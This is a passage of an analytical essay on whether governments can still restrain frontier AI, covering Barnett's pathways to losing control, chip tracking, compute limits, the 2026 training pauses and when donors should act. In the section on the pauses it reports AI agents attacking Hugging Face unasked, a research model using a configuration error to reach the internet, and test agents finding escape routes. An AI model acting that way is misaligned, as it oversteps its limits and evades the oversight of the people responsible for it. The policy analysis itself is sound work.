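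Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or do either after modification. He assumes that no existing model meets this broad definition. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If Amodei is right, some current models may already be close to meeting Barnett's definition.

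### Fifteen pathways

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Cheating the monitoring equipment |
| Compute limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
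| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; war or a more divided world | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Once researchers publish a better training method, no government can make people forget it. Losing track of chips is easier to reverse because officials can search for them, although smuggled chips leave few records. A state that refuses foreign inspectors can later decide to admit them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

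The pathways also make each other worse. Better algorithms are more dangerous if many chips are untracked, because people can run the algorithms on those chips unnoticed. Untracked chips also make states less willing to accept inspections, since a rival could pass every inspection and still have a hidden data centre.

By Barnett's ratings, eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to somebody building a dangerous model. Refusing inspections is one of the eight. A government might refuse them for only two years, but if a company trained a dangerous model during that time, the result could be permanent, so even a pathway marked "reversible" could do lasting harm.

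### Chips as a means of control

Governments have the most control over AI where its chips are made. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Barnett doesn't expect this to change soon, because new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but even a small untracked share can be enough for a dangerous training run. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and governments track 98% of them. The untracked 2% is 200,000 chips, twice as many as the training run above needs. If the stock tripled each year, governments would have to cut the untracked share by two-thirds each year to keep the number of untracked chips from growing.

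Barnett sees chips spreading both illegally and legally. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and in May the US government cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies. He would require new chips to report their location, and would have small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips.

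The United States already uses the chip supply to stay ahead of China. Anthropic, which stands to gain from this policy, argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and that export controls protect it. Barnett also favours export controls on chip-making equipment, because fewer factories are easier to monitor. But a country that can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own factories, and may not welcome inspectors from the country that cut it off. Export controls could therefore keep the supply concentrated for a while but make a later treaty harder to agree.

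### How algorithms wear away a compute limit

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a dangerous model needs r times the limit today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, then

years until it fits under the limit = log r / log g

| Compute needed today | Threefold gains a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
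| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12.6 years | 6 years | 3.4 years |

The estimates that Barnett cites run from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. After two years, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 9 at the low end and 3,600 at the high end. If the high estimate were right, a government that relied on the low one could think it had six years when it had less than two.

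The sixtyfold estimate comes from Barnett's own institute and measures "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. If a ban came before anyone had built the dangerous model, developers would have no outputs from it to train on, so a lower figure is probably more realistic.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually one consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would also require restricting research. Officials could interview researchers regularly, since still only fairly few people can advance the frontier, but interviews would achieve little once AI systems did the research. If restrictions on research halved the exponential rate of progress, every time in the table would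 double. The compute limit might itself slow research by restricting experiments.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather limit models' abilities than cap compute, by blocking models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Better algorithms don't weaken this kind of limit. But while inspectors can count chips before training starts, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to get rid of.

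OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure it during training, which would give some warning. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently. Regulators therefore couldn't yet compare different companies' figures.

### The pauses of 2026

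Barnett accepts that world leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections today. In 2026, the main signs of willingness to restrain AI came from the companies that build it.

That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). During the pause, agents testing the defences found ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI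 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, raised the idea of slowing AI so that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, could catch up.

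Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan. He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, an agreement among democracies to limit the pace of AI, and as much coordination with China as possible. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well.

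Anthropic acted on this in November, when it postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

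These pauses show that leading companies will accept some delay even when no law requires it, which was far from obvious a year earlier. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would take about nine such delays to add up to a year. Anthropic also kept running smaller research projects, and algorithms improve during a delay. At the rates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 12% to 38% in six weeks.

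The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though UA.News notes that a broker also began recommending them that day. One commentator UA.News cites thinks slower development would help AI companies financially, because each new model costs so much more than the last.

None of the companies is offering the kind of halt that Barnett wants governments to be able to impose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he doesn't say whether he would support a pause that included those states, and that the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

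In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But they want limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports their view that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the September pause did real competitive harm, and that shared rules would keep careful companies from losing out.

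Companies may be unable to agree on such rules by themselves, because competitors who slow down together could be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. President Trump and the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, are both sceptical about slowing down.

### Whether one country could act alone

A national slowdown would be much easier to arrange than a treaty. *America First* argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow AI alone. The case for a treaty rests largely on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States might have about that long before China caught up, if China kept its pace. It could have longer if Chinese developers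 depend heavily on copying American models. That time might be enough for the year of extra safety work that Amodei wants, but not for a ban lasting decades.

Other countries have to take part in anything longer. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow, and wants a United Nations process to design inspections that work between rivals. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the subject in September. They have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much more limited than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

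### Objections to the closing window

Governments may never have had the ability to restrain AI. If China and the United States would refuse inspections whatever the danger, they lose little when inspections become technically harder. The START treaties are some evidence that rivals can agree, but missiles earn no money, while profitable businesses use the same chips that train a dangerous model. The monitoring equipment isn't ready either. Barnett says it needs to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Until it does, the surest way to prove that chips aren't training anything may be to switch them off, which would make restraint far more expensive.

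Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, without probabilities, and his institute favours a halt. His table covers only ways in which governments could lose control, but some of their abilities may improve. By 2030 engineers could have monitoring equipment that inspectors trust, which might make a treaty easier to verify than it is today, even with more chips in the world.

Other people think the controls would do more harm than good. A long ban would delay medical advances, and Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Barak also warns that intrusive inspections could concentrate power. These are reasons not to impose a ban, but they don't settle whether governments should be able to impose one in an emergency. Several of Barnett's proposals, such as chip tracking, would also have much smaller downsides than a ban.

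A disaster could also revive political support for restraint, as thalidomide did for drug regulation. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which nobody was hurt, so a serious incident might well persuade governments to act. Barnett rates none of the political pathways in his table as almost impossible to reverse. But support would come too late if the disaster involved a model that anyone could download. For a model that could also spread and survive by itself, Barnett cites a report in which the research organisation RAND considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, though he thinks even these measures might fail.

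The paper gives no date, which is the most serious problem with using it to single out the late 2020s. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model can start building dangerous successors by itself. His advice to act early would sound equally reasonable in 2016 or 2036. The table of algorithmic gains comes closest to giving a date. If governments set a compute limit now and a dangerous model needed 1,000 times that much, algorithmic gains would bring it under the limit between 2028 and 2033. If it needed a million times as much, the range would be 2030 to 2039. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so nobody can say which range is right.

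## How to assess a claim, and whether to act now or wait

Many claims that a period is decisive leave out something important. Barnett's, for example, doesn't give a date. Seven questions help identify what is missing.

1. What is the outcome, and which years does the claim cover? Nobody can test a claim about "the future of AI", but people could check a claim about who will own most of the world's AI compute in 2040.
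2. How much would those years settle? Someone who believes the claim should expect her own best estimate of the outcome to move a lot by the end of them.
3. What would it cost to reverse the result, and how long would it take? Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.
4. What would have happened anyway? If several teams are about to build the same thing, the one that finishes first may only change the date.
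5. Who can affect the outcome, and do they know which way to push?
6. How do the years just before and just after compare? Anyone who singles out 2026 is also claiming that 2025 and 2027 matter less.
7. What would show the claim to be wrong, and by when?

A claim that a period is decisive needs a good answer to every question. For example, if people can easily reverse a choice they made in 2030, then 2030 wasn't decisive, no matter how many of them had a say in the choice.

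The last question is the easiest to skip. Makrehchi lists signs that AI is still developing like earlier technologies: simple scaling trends predict how well models perform, shortages of compute, energy and data limit progress, and audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm. These are worth watching, but each needs a number and a date before it could settle an argument. For example, someone might predict that serious incidents per million users will rise in both 2027 and 2028 even if more developers hire outside auditors.

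### Whether 2026 was decisive

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, published the collection *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* around the start of that year. According to its introduction, decisions made in 2026 would "help determine" where responsibility, power and opportunity end up. This claim hardly specifies an outcome, and every year helps determine what follows it, so nothing could show the claim to be wrong. One of the six contributors, Jessica Brandt, argues against the idea of a single decisive moment, comparing competition between the United States and China to a decathlon rather than a sprint.

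The specific predictions by McGuire and colleagues are easier to check. Kat Duffy expected 2026 to bring the first serious enforcement of AI laws. She was right that Illinois would make employers disclose AI-driven decisions from January. But legislators postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI and replaced Colorado's broad AI law, so neither took effect in 2026 as she expected. For high-risk AI in the EU, 2027 now looks more important than 2026.

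Chris McGuire predicted that, if progress continued, AI systems would be able to carry out week-long projects by themselves in 2026. He based this on Claude Opus 4.5, which in November 2025 could complete software tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 45 hours by December 2026, slightly more than a working week. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that METR's present tests can't reliably measure tasks that long, and that METR is building a new set. His prediction is plausible for software, but nobody can confirm it yet. Even if he is right, AI would fail about half of the 45-hour tasks, so a business would be unwise to leave a week's work to AI without checking it.

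It is also too early to judge the effect of selling advanced American chips to China. McGuire thought the sales could advance China's AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. The US government cleared some sales in May, but that doesn't mean the chips have been delivered, and models trained on them may not appear until 2027. McGuire put the American lead at seven months, and Amodei's more recent estimate doesn't show that the lead has shrunk.

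Michael Horowitz thought large binding international agreements on AI were unlikely in 2026, and he seems to have been right. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of a treaty. If anything, the lack of such agreements suggests that 2026 was not the year that decided the international rules.

Even if all these predictions had come true, they would show only that a lot happened in 2026, because none of the contributors estimates how hard the results would be to reverse. Second and Ho's lead times are a better argument that 2026 is decisive, since they make it about the last year to commit to a new chip factory that could supply chips in 2030. But that deadline affects only part of the supply, since companies can still upgrade old factories later.

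### Saving for a better moment

In his chapter on the hinge of history, MacAskill argues that if the present isn't especially influential, a donor might do better to save their money and give it later. Civilisation could last for billions of years, so waiting two centuries loses very little of the future, and the money grows in the meantime. At 5% a year after inflation, it would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years (1.05²⁰⁰).

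That figure exaggerates the gain, because the rest of the world would also get richer. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the world economy grows only sevenfold. Doing good may also become more expensive. *RPTP is a strong reason to consider giving later* gives an example in which investments return 7% a year while the cost of improving people's lives rises by 5%. The gap exists because investors prefer to benefit sooner and demand an extra 2% for waiting a year. A donor who doesn't share their impatience can do 2% more good by waiting a year. Over 200 years, that would compound to about 50 times as much good, so a present opportunity would have to be 50 times better than a later one, rather than 17,000 times, to justify spending now.

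Later donors may also know more. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing a project that works, and her successor would have an 80% chance. If success is worth 1 and failure nothing, passing on the money gains 0.2 on average. But the opportunities may get worse. If the donor's best project is worth 1, and her successor's has a 10% chance of being worth 2 and a 90% chance of being worth 0.5, the later project is worth 0.65 on average, so the donor should spend the money herself.

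Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A patient philanthropist is one who cares about future benefits as much as present ones. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, includes a formula for how fast a household should spend a fixed sum, which also fits a donor who is the only one funding a cause:

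share of the fund to spend each year = r − (r − δ)/γ

Here r is the rate of return, γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value, and δ is the rate at which the donor discounts the future. If every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to δ.

Even a patient donor has some reason to discount the future, because saved money may turn out to be useless. A war could destroy the fund, or later trustees could abandon its purpose. MacAskill notes that the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in belongs in δ. With γ at 1, a donor who puts that risk at 0.5% a year should spend 0.5% of her fund each year, and one who puts it at 5% should spend 5%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports similar results from a toy model. If AGI is about ten years away, the best plan in the model is to spend 5% a year for the first decade. If it is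 a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

A patient donor also has to decide which emergencies justify spending. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell thought that even COVID-19 probably didn't, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay to reduce it. He would wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, or until the fund was large enough to deal better with the next pandemic.

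MacAskill now takes seriously the possibility that such a moment is only years away, but in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* he still argues that large donors should save most of their money to spend during an intelligence explosion. He reasons that their investments might grow 10- to 100-fold first, and that AI systems could then do work that charities struggle to hire people for.

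In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of her present philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends 30–50%, partly because many future donors already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would make up half of this year's funding. If she waits until it has grown tenfold, the other donors' shares will have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion might be 1% of the trillion dollars they could give each year. In Trammell's 2024 model, when two donors differ in patience, the less patient one pays for everything at first and the more patient one pays for everything later. If most of the money for AI safety will arrive late anyway, one more donor has less reason to wait.

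Manifund, which distributes donations and so would gain if people gave sooner, also argues that new organisations need years to learn what works and earn trust. This is the more convincing objection, since MacAskill also worries that AI labour may not be able to speed up learning from experience. Both sides favour spending now on whatever will help donors give well later. MacAskill also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because a few thousand dollars won't use up today's good opportunities.

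### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice gives up something valuable if people could learn more by waiting, because they can no longer change their minds. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion independently that year. Someone who only compares average outcomes overlooks this loss and will make irreversible choices too often.

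Suppose a company is considering releasing a model's weights. The release is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm, and a year of testing would show which. Releasing the weights now is worth 1 unit on average. If the company waits, half the time it finds that the model is safe and releases it, for a gain of 9 units, because the delay reduces the benefit by 1 unit. The other half of the time, it keeps the weights private and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 units on average, which is better than releasing now, even though releasing now also has a positive expected value.

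An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that if AI might cut the cost of fixing a problem from $10 billion today to $5 billion in ten years, donors have less reason to hurry and more reason to look for problems that are irreversible. This argument leaves out the harm a problem does during those ten years, which for a disease could easily outweigh the saving.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A government that spends five years studying whether to track AI chips may never find the ones sold in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports waiting only if the options that waiting keeps open are worth more than those it closes.

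### A break-even calculation

Suppose that acting now costs 10. Waiting costs 5 if the window stays open, perhaps because the same measure will be cheaper later, and 100 if the window closes. If the chance of closure is p, then

expected cost of waiting = 5(1 − p) + 100p = 5 + 95p

This equals 10 when p is 5/95, or about 5.3%. Above that, acting now is better. If the chance of closure is 1% a year, a five-year wait carries a 4.9% risk, so waiting is slightly better. At 2% a year, the risk is 9.6%, so acting now is better. With numbers like these, people could have good reason to act now even if the window will probably stay open.

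But acting early could make a mistake permanent. Suppose a mistake would cost 40, and people who waited would avoid it.

| Chance of a permanent mistake | Expected cost of acting now | Chance of closure needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 14 | 9.5% |
| 25% | 20 | 15.8% |
| 50% | 30 | 26.3% |

If the chance of closure is 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 14.5. Acting now is clearly better if it carries no risk of a mistake, but worse if the risk is 25%. If people could correct the mistake, for example through a sunset clause that reduced the loss from 40 to 4, acting with a 25% risk would have an expected loss of 11 and would again be better than waiting.

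The answer also depends heavily on how bad closure would be. If the loss were a million instead of 100, and acting early carried no risk of a mistake, a 0.0005% chance of closure would justify acting. Anyone could then defend almost any measure by imagining a bad enough disaster. But a permanent mistake might be just as bad as closure. If each would mean a loss of a million, the smaller losses hardly matter, and acting is better only if closure is more likely than a mistake. MacAskill points out that people have no good theory of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value, which is a reason to distrust any calculation that depends on them.

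### False urgency and false calm

False urgency means acting as if a window were closing when it isn't, while false calm means assuming the window will stay open, and so waiting, when it is about to close.

The people who hurry often don't suffer the consequences. Vinh Nguyen, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection, reports that more than 80% of critical infrastructure companies in the United States, Britain and Germany use AI-generated code, including in medical devices and energy networks, and 70% rate its security risk as moderate or high. If those companies hurried because they feared falling behind, patients and electricity customers share the risk. A rushed law can also hurt small companies more than large ones, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more sales.

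Waiting too long mostly harms people later. Some of them are too young to vote now, and others live in countries that have no say over frontier AI, so the politicians who decide to wait are unlikely to answer to them. It is also hard to learn from either acting needlessly or waiting too long. If a government acts and no disaster follows, nobody can be sure whether the measure worked or was unnecessary. If it waits too long, it may discover the mistake only when it can no longer correct it.

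An AI company can gain from both errors at once, because urgency about competitors helps it raise money for data centres and calm about the risks helps it avoid regulation. Governments can also make both errors at once. McGuire expects that regulating AI in the United States will be difficult if Chinese companies close the gap, so urgency about the race could make the government less concerned about safety.

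People who don't know when AGI will arrive have to prepare for both early and late dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering how likely each date is and how much good one could do if AGI arrived then. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI comes early, and a researcher's work would do twice as much good if it comes early as if it comes late. The early case then has a weight of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, and the late case has a weight of 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, so she shouldn't ignore either.

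A commenter on *Broad timelines* expects work aimed at an early AGI to remain quite useful if AGI comes late, but expects work aimed at a late AGI to be less useful if it comes early. For researchers, wrongly assuming that AGI will come early may therefore be less harmful than wrongly assuming that it will come late. This doesn't hold for a donor who has already spent everything, or for a government that has passed a law it can't easily repeal.

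Some measures are worth taking whether or not the chance to influence AI development is shrinking, because they cost little and help preserve that chance. Governments could pay engineers to finish developing the equipment for checking what a rival's chips are doing, then leave it unused until they have a treaty. Companies could monitor their AI agents, which Nguyen recommends for security and which would also help investigators after an accident. Donors could make small grants to new organisations now and give more later to the ones that do well.

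The break-even calculation gives a rough idea of what such a measure is worth. Suppose it costs 2 and cuts the chance of closure by 60%. If that chance was 10%, the expected cost of waiting falls from 14.5 to 8.8, a net saving of 3.7 after subtracting the cost of the measure. If the chance was only 1%, the measure costs about 1.4 more than it saves. It is worth taking once the chance of closure exceeds about 3.5%, which is lower than the 5.3% needed to justify acting now even with no risk of a mistake.
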